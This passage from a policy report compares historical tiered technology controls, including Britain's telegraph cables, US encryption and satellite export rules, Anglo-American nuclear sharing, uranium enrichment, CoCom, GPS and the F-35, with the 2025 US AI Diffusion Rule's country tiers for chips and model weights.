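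The most famous interception came in January 1917, when the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Germany had no cables of its own, so it sent the coded message over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Britain waited to show the message to the United States until it had obtained a second copy in Mexico, partly to hide that it was reading American diplomatic traffic. The telegram helped turn American opinion against Germany, and the United States entered the war in April, though German submarine attacks were at least as important a cause.

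Britain gained this intelligence only because it let other countries use its telegraph cables. A network that served only the British Empire would have carried fewer foreign secrets, and other countries would have built a larger network of their own sooner. Britain also had to be able to read the traffic and destroy rival cables. An AI provider can read its customers' requests, but nobody can remove an open-weight model from thousands of private computers.

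British control of undersea telegraph cables lasted far longer than any AI developer's lead so far. American, German and French firms competed on the North Atlantic from the 1880s, but a British group of companies dominated most other routes until the 1920s. Radio then gave customers an alternative, and in the 1930s shortwave competition and the Depression almost bankrupted the cable companies.

### Encryption in two strengths

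Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies generally needed a licence to export it. Many therefore made two versions of a product. Netscape, for example, sold a web browser with 128-bit keys at home and offered a 40-bit version abroad. The foreign version had about a trillion possible keys, and the domestic one had some 300 trillion trillion times as many.

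The United States limited the strength of encryption keys in exported software so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. How much they learned remains secret, so nobody outside government can measure the gain. The weak keys soon became easy for others to break. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

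Software also crossed borders more easily than spinning mules had. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread over the internet after 1991, and its supporters later published the code as a printed book, which they could legally send abroad. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The count did not measure how many sales American firms had lost, but it undermined the argument that American controls kept strong encryption scarce.

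The US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most encryption products, regardless of key length, after a technical review. Software firms had lobbied hard for the change, online commerce needed secure payments, and the controls were being challenged in court.

In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak export-strength keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. This exposed Americans to a weakness that their government had intended for foreigners.

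### Satellites as weapons

The satellite controls began with a dispute about China. In 1996, a Chinese rocket failed while carrying a satellite built by Loral, an American company. Loral and Hughes, another American company whose satellite had been on a different failed launch, allegedly helped the Chinese find the causes. Critics feared that the advice would improve China's ballistic missiles, and Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999. Manufacturers then had to obtain thousands of separate licences (Los Angeles Times, 2000) under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even though their customers included allies.

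It is unclear what the United States gained in security. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) recommends research into how much the rules slowed China, which suggests that nobody had established this. The commercial losses attracted much more attention, but estimates vary widely. The Space Review reported that the American share of satellite manufacturing fell from an average of 83 per cent before the change to 50 per cent. Breaking Defense cited a Washington think tank's estimate that it fell from about 70 per cent to less than 30 per cent by 2008. A 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory estimated that it fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

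Estimates of lost sales differ just as widely. Companies in the Air Force study blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or about $600 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated that the United States lost $21 billion of satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, or about $2 billion a year.

The State Department never accepted that its rules explained the decline, and blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. Hoffner also blames the collapse of the telecoms boom in the early 2000s, which bankrupted the satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. European firms did sell satellites advertised as "ITAR-free", meaning without controlled American parts, starting with the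 French company Alcatel in 2002. But the most profitable of these models contained American components that suppliers had exported without the necessary licences, and by 2013 its manufacturer had abandoned the line.

Hoffner's best argument is that many of the satellites behind the high American share of 1996 to 1998 were ordered earlier in the decade, when ITAR already applied. Satellite statistics record revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. By 2009 the American share was close to its old level, and in 2013 it reached 69 per cent, with ITAR still in force. This recovery contradicts William Reinsch, a former head of US export administration, who described the loss as "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

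The same delay also weakens Hoffner's argument, because many satellites launched during the slump of 2002 to 2005 would have been ordered just after Congress tightened the rules. The controls probably cost American firms some sales and encouraged foreign competitors, but the market-share figures cannot separate their effect from that of the telecoms crash. The figures also give little support to the claim that the damage was permanent.

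The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's export control list in November 2014. Complaints from industry helped bring about the change. In a government survey, 223 companies said export rules had encouraged foreigners to offer ITAR-free products. Hoffner gives more weight to budget cuts, which reduced the Defense Department's space spending by 62 per cent and made manufacturers need commercial customers more. Congress also kept the ban on sales to China, so legislators could relax the rules for allies without appearing to help a rival.

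### Monopoly profits or widespread use

The textile manufacturers who opposed machinery exports assumed that a country gets rich by keeping a profitable industry to itself. Some international relations scholars hold a broader version of this view, called leading-sector theory. According to the theory, a country that pioneers a fast-growing industry earns monopoly profits until others catch up, and those profits help pay for new inventions and military strength. In Drezner's summary, great powers have reached the top through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the theory.

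In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that lasting advantage comes from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and make other inventions more valuable. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology through its own industries fastest gains the most, even if the technology was invented elsewhere. To do this, it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular factory or office, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

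Ding attributes past economic leadership to the spread of technology across many industries. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it trained many mechanics, partly through evening lectures, and mechanised a wide range of industries. In the late 19th century Germany had the best chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading industries, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and raised its productivity in the 1990s.

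The theories lead to different policies on foreign access. If leading-sector theory is right, a government should withhold whatever would let foreigners build a competing industry but sell them the product, since much of the monopoly profit comes from foreign buyers. Britain did this when it kept its spinning machines at home and exported cloth. An AI leader would similarly guard model weights and advanced chips while selling the hosted service widely. This approach is less secure for AI than it was for textiles because competitors can use the answers they buy to train their own models, a technique called distillation, whereas foreign buyers couldn't work out how to build the machines from the cloth.

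Under Ding's theory, keeping foreigners out does little for the leader because it does not help American hospitals or factories use AI well. It can also do harm if it drives away foreign engineers. Ding complains that US policymakers are "fixated on preventing cutting-edge innovations from leaking to China" and calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who would add to America's pool of AI talent. However, the theory implies that exclusion could be very damaging to a country if its ordinary businesses went without good AI for many years. That country would fall further behind than one whose best laboratories received each new model a few months late.

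In 1914, Britain's cables gave it intelligence and the ability to isolate an enemy. Neither theory accounts for these gains, because both concern economic growth. A government might therefore accept Ding's account of growth and still want control over foreign access for use in a crisis.

In a roundtable on *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang doubts that Japan is a fair test of Ding's theory, since it had a much smaller population than the United States and failed to reform its economy. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real because its output reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s. This answers the point about size better than the one about reform, because Japan's slow adoption of computers may have been only one symptom of wider stagnation.

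Drezner finds Ding's theory persuasive about the past but of little help to governments, because they cannot easily tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get some indication from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also objects that the benefits take decades to appear, far longer than politicians plan ahead.

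Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask in the same roundtable whether AI might be different because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own spread. Firms that adopted electricity had to wait for people to redesign factories and train staff. If AI systems can do much of the equivalent work themselves, the delay that Ding's argument depends on would shrink, and a short period of exclusive access would be worth more than it was with any of the earlier technologies.

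## How did the United States share nuclear, navigation and defence technology among allies?

American encryption controls gave most foreign customers the same weakened product, whether or not they lived in an allied country. In other fields, the United States gave some allies more access than others. It gave Britain bomb designs that it refused to West Germany, and it sold reactor fuel to dozens of countries but kept the production method secret. Allied armed forces could use a better satellite navigation signal than allied airlines could. Later, among the countries that helped fund a new fighter aircraft, those that paid more got more say in it.

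### Britain and the bomb

Britain at first led the United States in atomic bomb research. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, would make an extremely powerful bomb. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, British officials were so confident of their lead that they showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had already warned against leaving the work to the Americans, saying that however much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse" to putting himself "completely at his mercy".

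A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge called its early research "a dwindling asset". The Americans were now reluctant to let British scientists join their much larger project. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries pooled their work for the rest of the war, and each promised not to use the bomb against an enemy without the other's consent.

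Churchill and Roosevelt agreed in 1944 to continue full nuclear collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told no one in his government, so Congress did not know of the promise when it debated the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also called the McMahon Act. After news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, legislators changed the title of one section of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The final act made no exception for allies, covered civilian as well as military secrets, and allowed the death penalty for passing them on.

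British ministers disagreed about whether to build a bomb alone. In October 1946 the two main economic ministers argued that the country could not afford a uranium plant, which would cost £30–40 million over five years. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." A British Academy chronology dates the exchange to October, but Brown places Bevin's remark at the secret meeting of January 1947 that approved the bomb. The economic ministers were not at that meeting. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2022) notes that NATO was still more than two years away, so Britain had no formal American promise of protection. It adds that Washington knew Britain was the country most likely to build a bomb next, because British scientists were coming home from the American project. The McMahon Act could therefore only delay a British bomb.

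Britain still had two sources of leverage over the United States. It could veto American use of the bomb under the Quebec Agreement, and it received half of the uranium shipped from the Belgian Congo while the American programme was critically short of it. In January 1948, Britain gave up the veto and let the United States have more uranium in return for some technical information, which the Americans could stop supplying. When the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain pressed for complete collaboration, but it had already given up its best leverage. Early in 1950, Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for Moscow, and the talks collapsed.

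Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952 and decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1956 the US Air Force agreed to share some of its targeting plans, now that Britain had bombers and a few weapons for them. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared that Soviet missiles had overtaken their own. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, quickly proposed to President Eisenhower that they pool their efforts. A joint declaration, printed in Hansard (1957), committed Eisenhower to ask Congress to change the law. Congress changed it on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day.

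The amended law put allies into tiers. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* and the section that follows it let the president give an ally what it needs to plan its defence, train its forces and build compatible delivery systems. The president may share weapon-design secrets only with an ally that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", so an ally must first do much of the work without American help. Within a year of the amendment, Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had more limited agreements, and only Britain had the full exchange. France tested a bomb in 1960 but still got no agreement comparable to Britain's, although American officials later helped it in secret.

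Britain's own bomb improved its bargaining position. It met the legal test for cooperation, left the United States little reason to hide what British scientists already knew, and gave Britain something to exchange. At an early meeting under the agreement, American experts were surprised by how much their British colleagues knew about some aspects of design. But the bomb did not bring cooperation by itself, since the agreement came nearly six years after Britain's first test. Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act unfair to allies, but it took Sputnik to weaken the opposition in Washington. A British Academy paper observes that British officials often expected the bomb to bring influence with the United States but rarely explained how.

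Cooperation then made Britain more dependent. In 1962 President Kennedy agreed to supply Polaris submarine missiles, and in 1982 the Reagan administration agreed to supply their successor, Trident II, which Britain leases. *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles* (Burr, 2021) presents declassified papers showing that the United States expected something in return. The Nixon and Carter administrations linked their help to freer American use of Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean, and the Reagan administration wanted Britain to slow its withdrawal from Belize, a former colony. Washington also refused some requests, as in 1973, when Britain wanted missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. The White House feared trouble in Congress and in arms talks with Moscow, and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought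 relations with France would suffer if Britain moved so far ahead. Britain instead developed its own system for getting warheads past Moscow's defences, which the United States helped to test.

Britain accepted this dependence on American missiles but insisted on being able to fire them by itself. In March 1982, the Cabinet reasoned that nobody could foresee American attitudes to defending Europe over the next 30 to 40 years. According to Nonproarchive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), in 2024 the two governments were amending their Mutual Defense Agreement to run indefinitely, so that it would no longer need renewing every ten years. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* describes the two countries' newest warhead projects as separate but parallel.

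### Reactor fuel in exchange for promises

The McMahon Act also stopped the United States from sharing civil nuclear technology with other countries. Eisenhower proposed sharing it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, and Congress changed the law the following year. The United States would help other countries build research reactors and power stations if they promised not to use the help for weapons and accepted inspections or other checks.

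The United States could enforce this bargain partly because it controlled the fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment plants raise this to the 2 to 4 per cent that most power reactors need, but they can also raise it to the more than 90 per cent needed for bombs. The United States had three large plants, built for its own bombs, and for years it was the only country that sold enrichment abroad on a large scale. A typical large reactor needs a third of its fuel replaced every 18 months, according to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986). A country that built American-type reactors therefore needed a supplier for decades, although its reactors could run for months or years after a cut-off.

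At first the US government avoided ranking its customers. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the plants, charged foreigners the same prices as Americans and promised them "equitable access", which officials interpreted as first come, first served. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explained in early 1975 that the reasoning was that favouring some customers would weaken confidence in the United States as a dependable supplier, and that non-discrimination was itself a major asset in nuclear diplomacy.

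This policy failed when demand exceeded supply. The commission estimated that its plants could fuel power stations with a combined capacity of at most 320,000 megawatts. It stopped signing contracts in June 1974, and by the end of that month it had signed for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Together these exceeded its limit by 44,000 megawatts. If it had strictly followed the order of requests, Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and western Europe only 1 of 33. Officials thought this unfair and moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. They moved a sixth to Puerto Rico so that every customer in the United States and its territories got what it had asked for.

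During the suspension, the commission signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had promised them fuel. This put Egypt ahead of West Germany, a NATO ally, in the queue. The contracts would lapse unless each country also concluded a new cooperation agreement.

The commission answered 45 other foreign requests with only conditional contracts, which depended on regulators allowing the use of recycled plutonium as fuel. It then stopped taking new orders. On 6 August 1974, two days before announcing his resignation, Nixon assured these customers that the United States would supply them regardless of what the regulators decided. GAO warned that the United States might lose export earnings and the leverage it had over other countries' nuclear policies as the dominant supplier.

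President Ford's advisers wanted to build new capacity quickly so that foreigners would see the United States as a reliable supplier, according to a memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library. Another White House paper in the same library gave an informal target of supplying about half of foreign demand outside the communist countries. Meeting that target as well as American demand would take about ten new plants over 20 years. One plan was for a private plant that foreign investors could partly own without having access to its secret technology, according to the *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* (Office of the Historian).

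European governments were already working on competing plants when the United States closed its order books, so Montange overstates the effect of that decision in writing that it forced foreign governments to develop them. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, through the company that became Urenco, and France was organising a second group, Eurodif. In March 1974, three months before the suspension, the commission's Brussels office reported that Europeans had little interest in long-term American contracts, partly because they expected to buy from these two suppliers. Many applied at the last minute, perhaps because the oil crisis had enlarged their nuclear plans and they doubted that the new plants would open on time. The suspension then gave them another reason to finish the plants. Iran became a part-owner of Eurodif, even though it had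 received special treatment in Washington.

The American position in the nuclear market weakened over the following decades, though more slowly in fuel than in reactors. US companies won 86 per cent of reactor exports outside the communist bloc in 1970–73 but less than half in 1974–79, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). American enrichment plants still served most foreign reactors in 1977. In 1998 and early 1999, the privatised American supplier, USEC, won about 41 per cent of new long-term enrichment sales, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nuclear Monitor, a campaign group's publication, put Urenco's share of the world enrichment market at 31 per cent in December 2013. The enrichment figures measure different things, but they show that several suppliers had replaced one.

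Bad forecasts and high costs probably did more damage than the closed order books. American officials overestimated demand about tenfold, spent billions of dollars on capacity, and promised to pay for over $1 billion of electricity that their plants never used. By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich nearly twice as much uranium as it needed, and the United States owned three-quarters of the excess capacity. Montange cites an estimate that Urenco's costs were about $90 per unit of enrichment, while the US government was promising to charge no more than $135. Urenco's centrifuges also used far less electricity than the old American plants.

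Restrictions meant to stop the spread of weapons are harder to blame for lost American sales. A 1978 law promised reliable fuel to countries with effective non-proliferation policies, but it also tightened export conditions, and customers complained about slow licences. GAO found little evidence that the law itself had cost American firms any sales, although earlier restrictions had contributed to the loss of reactor orders in Brazil and Iran. A country that disliked American conditions could now buy fuel elsewhere, so the United States could demand less.

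### CoCom and the discipline of allies

The United States could keep technology from the Soviet Union only if its allies refused the same sales. In 1949 it and several west European governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which met in Paris. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members had no treaty, and each carried out the committee's decisions under its own export law.

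CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. The industrial list caused most of the arguments, because European firms wanted to trade with the East. A company that wanted to sell a listed item applied to its own government. For less advanced goods, that government could often decide alone and inform the other members. For sensitive goods, it had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could veto. Adding an item to a list also required unanimity, so the United States could block a French sale but could not extend the embargo without French consent. Members also treated some opponents more leniently than others, for example by making it easier from 1985 to sell many goods to China than to the Soviet Union.

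Washington could also put pressure on allies without going through the committee. A 1951 law allowed it to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, and US rules covered the resale of American parts. In 1982 President Reagan went further and tried to stop European companies from using American technology on a Soviet gas pipeline. The allies had accepted a veto that they shared, but they did not accept a ban that Washington imposed alone. Even Margaret Thatcher's government, one of the closest to Reagan, told British firms to honour their contracts. Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months.

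The most serious known breach of the CoCom rules involved two companies from loyal member states. From 1982 to 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered four large milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. They could cut ship propellers very precisely, which helps submarines run quietly. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The application to the Japanese government described simpler machines that needed no exception, so no other member could veto the sale. CoCom had a small staff and no inspectors, and relied on each government to check its own exporters. It learned of the sale only when an employee of a Japanese trading company reported it in 1985.

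Japan at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. After the United States pressed the case in 1987, Japanese police arrested two of the company's managers, the parent company's two most senior executives resigned, and Japan raised its penalties for illegal exports and hired more inspectors. In 1988 Congress banned imports from the two offending companies for three years and barred their parent companies from most US government contracts. The United States could punish the companies because both companies needed the American market and both governments wanted American protection. It remains unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, which had already begun making its submarines quieter.

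The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia and gave no member a veto over another's exports. The allies had accepted such a veto under CoCom mainly because they feared the same enemy.

### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System, or GPS, is a set of American military satellites that broadcast time signals, which receivers use to calculate their position. From the 1990s the United States offered two tiers of service. Its own forces and approved allied ones used an encrypted, accurate signal. Everyone else got a free signal to which the US military added deliberate errors, a practice called selective availability. A civilian receiver could typically be off by up to 100 metres, when it might otherwise have been off by 10 or 20.

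American agencies soon had reasons of their own to avoid the restriction. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces had too few military receivers and used many civilian ones, so the Pentagon switched off the errors it had deliberately added to the civilian signal. Engineers also found that a fixed station at a known position could measure the errors and broadcast corrections to nearby users. The US Coast Guard broadcast such corrections to ships, even while the Pentagon was still degrading the signal.

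President Clinton ended selective availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, in May 2000, after the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region without degrading it everywhere. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites without the feature, so that users would not have to worry about its return.

European governments approved money for a rival system, Galileo, in March 2002, almost two years after they had gained access to the accurate GPS signal, so better accuracy was not their main reason. The European Commission had argued in 1999 that Europe should not rely on a foreign military system for its aircraft, ships and other transport. The United States, which ran GPS, gave civilian users no contractual guarantee of service and could restrict the signal in a crisis without consulting them. The Commission also wanted European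 companies to win a share of a growing market. The French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that without such projects, Europeans would become vassals of the United States.

The Pentagon objected to Galileo, chiefly because one of its planned signals overlapped with a new American military signal, so the United States could not have jammed Galileo in a war without jamming its own forces. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to change the signal, and the two sides agreed to make their civilian services compatible. Galileo opened for general use in December 2016, over 14 years after the decision to fund it. Europe had by then spent roughly €10 billion to protect itself against losing access to GPS, which Europeans had continued to use for free. Most new phones now receive both systems.

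Galileo also has tiers, including an encrypted service for governments. After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the other members refused to let it take part in the most sensitive work on that service, although British companies had helped build the system. In 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to study building its own system, but it abandoned the idea two years later, when the estimated cost was £3–5 billion. Britain had built its own atomic bomb in 1952 rather than accept exclusion by the United States, but it already had access to the American military signal for navigation.

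### The F-35 and Turkey's removal

The United States developed the F-35 fighter with eight other countries and ranked them by how much they contributed. Britain, the only partner at the first level, pledged about $2 billion, or roughly a tenth of the original development budget. Italy and the Netherlands joined at the second level with about $1 billion and $800 million. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey joined at the third level with $110 million to $175 million each. Partners at higher levels had more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office. Companies from every partner country could compete for work, but the programme did not guarantee them a fixed share. Some people have since proposed the same structure for AI.

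Even Britain did not get everything it wanted. In 2006 it threatened to withdraw from the F-35 project unless it received the technology to operate and maintain its aircraft independently. The United States gave it enough assurances to stay, but an American official said in 2009 that no partner would receive the software's source code. Israel, which was not a full partner, later got permission to add some of its own systems. A country's partnership level was therefore a better guide to its role in the project than to its access to the technology. Every operator also depended on the United States for software updates and many spare parts, and would struggle to use the aircraft for long without them.

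Turkey planned to buy 100 F-35s, and Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. Turkey also wanted long-range air defences, but years of talks about buying the American Patriot system had failed over price, technology sharing and other terms, and in 2017 it ordered the S-400 from Russia. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would gather data on how to detect the F-35 and that Russia would obtain that data. They warned Turkey that it could not have both. The first Russian components arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme.

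Washington protected the aircraft's secrets and warned other buyers by carrying out the threat, but it did not change Turkey's mind. Turkey lost aircraft it had already paid more than $1 billion for, and its companies lost future work. The United States had to find new suppliers, at an estimated cost of $500–600 million. Turkey kept the Russian system and test-fired it in 2020. It also kept developing its own fighter, Kaan, whose prototype first flew in February 2024 with American engines.

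### Accepting a lower tier or building an alternative

Allies usually accepted a lower tier when it met most of their needs and the alternative was far too expensive. Norway and Denmark had no prospect of building a stealth fighter, so a small say in the American one was better than none. Most countries with American reactors had little reason to build enrichment plants while the United States served customers in order and at equal prices. Allies were also more willing to accept a lower tier if they had some influence over the rules, as they did in CoCom, where a small member's veto counted as much as the American one. They had no such influence in the pipeline dispute, and they resisted.

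Allies built their own versions when they most needed the technology in situations where American interests might differ from theirs. Britain made this argument for its bomb and Europe made it for Galileo, and neither needed to have been treated badly by the United States for it to apply. Europe went ahead with Galileo after the civilian GPS signal had improved, and began work on uranium enrichment while American fuel was still freely available. Broken promises and sudden policy changes, such as the McMahon Act and the 1974 halt to new American orders for enriched fuel, strengthened a case that some officials were already making.

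An ally also needed the means to build an alternative. Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and the Europeans had a cheaper way to enrich uranium and could divide the cost among several governments. Turkey could build an airframe but still needed foreign engines. The alternative did not have to match the American one. Britain had only a few bombs when the US Air Force began to share its plans, and Urenco, the European enrichment company, improved its customers' bargaining position long before it rivalled the American enrichment industry in size.

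Building an alternative took time, however. Britain's first bomb took almost six years, and Galileo took more than 14. An AI model can fall behind the frontier within a year, whereas a bomb or navigation signal remains useful for decades. The parts needed for AI may also be harder to obtain. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the civil goods that nuclear exporters control because of their possible military use. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

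## How did the United States sort countries for AI chips and model weights?

Most advanced AI chips are American designs or come from factories that depend on American technology, so the US government can restrict their sale even between two foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports with both civil and military uses, began restricting AI exports in October 2022, when it required a licence to send advanced chips to China and restricted the machines for making them. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) later explained that officials feared the Chinese armed forces would use AI to plan operations and design weapons, and the authorities would use it to watch citizens.

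A Chinese company could still try to buy the chips through another country. From November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) required licences to export them to more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also required a licence for exports to any company whose ultimate parent was based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, even if the company operated elsewhere.

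### Three groups of countries

Britain and Brazil could still import as many chips as they could pay for. That would have changed under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule required a licence for the most powerful chips in every country, but exempted some buyers and gave others a limited allowance.

Eighteen allies and partners were largely exempt: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Officials chose places where they expected companies to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies, and where the government worked to stop buyers from passing chips on. Officials published no scores or thresholds for either test.

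Nothing changed for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cambodia. Officials would still refuse applications by default. The United States has since lifted Cambodia's arms-embargo designation.

All other countries, from Portugal and Poland to India and Brazil, went into a middle group. The bureau would normally approve licences for a middle country until the licensed chips reached a cap, and refuse them afterwards. The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide, converts the cap into about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each. As chips became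 more powerful, the cap would have covered fewer of them. A government could get its cap raised, at most doubled, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips.

Each buyer in a middle country could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 high-end chips, without a licence. The bureau counted only licensed chips towards the cap, so these small orders did not use it up.

An order of 1,700 chips is far too small for training a frontier model. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, all 1,700 would need more than four and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the rule began to control a model's weights. All 50,000 chips in a national cap, running together in one place, could do it in about two months. But the bureau expected frontier developers to use several hundred thousand such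 chips by 2027.

### Room for approved companies

The rule expanded the validated end-user programme for data-centre operators, through which companies could apply for more chips. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 exempt places could get a single approval for data centres almost anywhere. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its computing power in countries outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. A cloud provider with a million high-end chips could therefore have installed 70,000 in Portugal, more than Portugal's national cap.

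A company based in a middle country could apply for approval country by country. Its limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 chips) at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion (about 320,000 chips) in 2027. The bureau set these limits to stay about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Several approved companies could each have the full amount in the same country, and none of it counted towards the national cap.

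By 2027, one approved company could have had more than six times as many chips as the cap allowed for all the unapproved companies in its country combined. The rule put much tighter limits on computing power that American officials had not inspected than on computing power in general. It also made it easy for a middle country to get a large data centre through an American cloud company, but the country would then have depended on an American operator as well as on American chips.

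### The first control on model weights

The rule also required a licence for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Companies from the United States and the 18 exempt places could receive these weights without a licence, and could keep them in a middle country if they met security conditions. For other companies, officials would apply a presumption of refusal. The bureau reasoned that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model. It used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together, but accepted that a better measure might appear.

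American jurisdiction extended to model weights that foreign developers produced abroad on chips made with American technology. A French company that trained such a model in France would have needed an American licence to sell the weights to a Brazilian company.

Open-weight models were exempt. No known open model had used 10²⁶ operations at the time, and the bureau judged that the benefits to researchers and small firms currently outweighed the risks. Closed models less capable than the best open model were exempt too, since no one would have a reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a stronger open one. Once Kimi K3 was out, for example, every closed model weaker than it would have been exempt.

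People could still use any model over the internet, and foreign employees of American or allied companies could work with its weights. In June 2026, the US government used a different legal route to restrict both kinds of access to two Anthropic models.

### The same order from Germany, Portugal and China

Suppose three companies, from Germany, Portugal and China, each order 30,000 high-end chips in early 2025 under the rule. At 15,800 TPP a chip, each order comes to 474 million TPP.

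The German company needs no licence. It certifies that it will not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model whose weights the rule controls. Because the order exceeds 253 million TPP, the supplier must also send this certificate to the bureau. The company can order the same amount again a month later.

The Portuguese company's order is more than 17 times the small-order limit, so its supplier applies for a licence and attaches the purchase order. Officials would normally approve the application, but the order uses up 60 per cent of Portugal's cap, which runs until the end of 2027. If a second Portuguese company then ordered the same number, the total would reach 948 million TPP, which is above the cap, and officials would refuse the second order. The Portuguese government could offer Washington assurances and perhaps get the cap doubled to 1.58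 billion, enough for three such orders. Alternatively, the second company could become a validated end user, with its own limit of 633 million TPP, or rent capacity from an American cloud provider.

The Chinese company's supplier also needs a licence, which officials would refuse by default. The small-order exemption does not apply to China, so cutting the order from 30,000 chips to 30 would make no difference.

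Neither the Portuguese nor the Chinese company could avoid this by ordering through a German subsidiary, because the exemption for Germany covered only companies whose ultimate parent was also in an exempt country.

### Arguments over the rule

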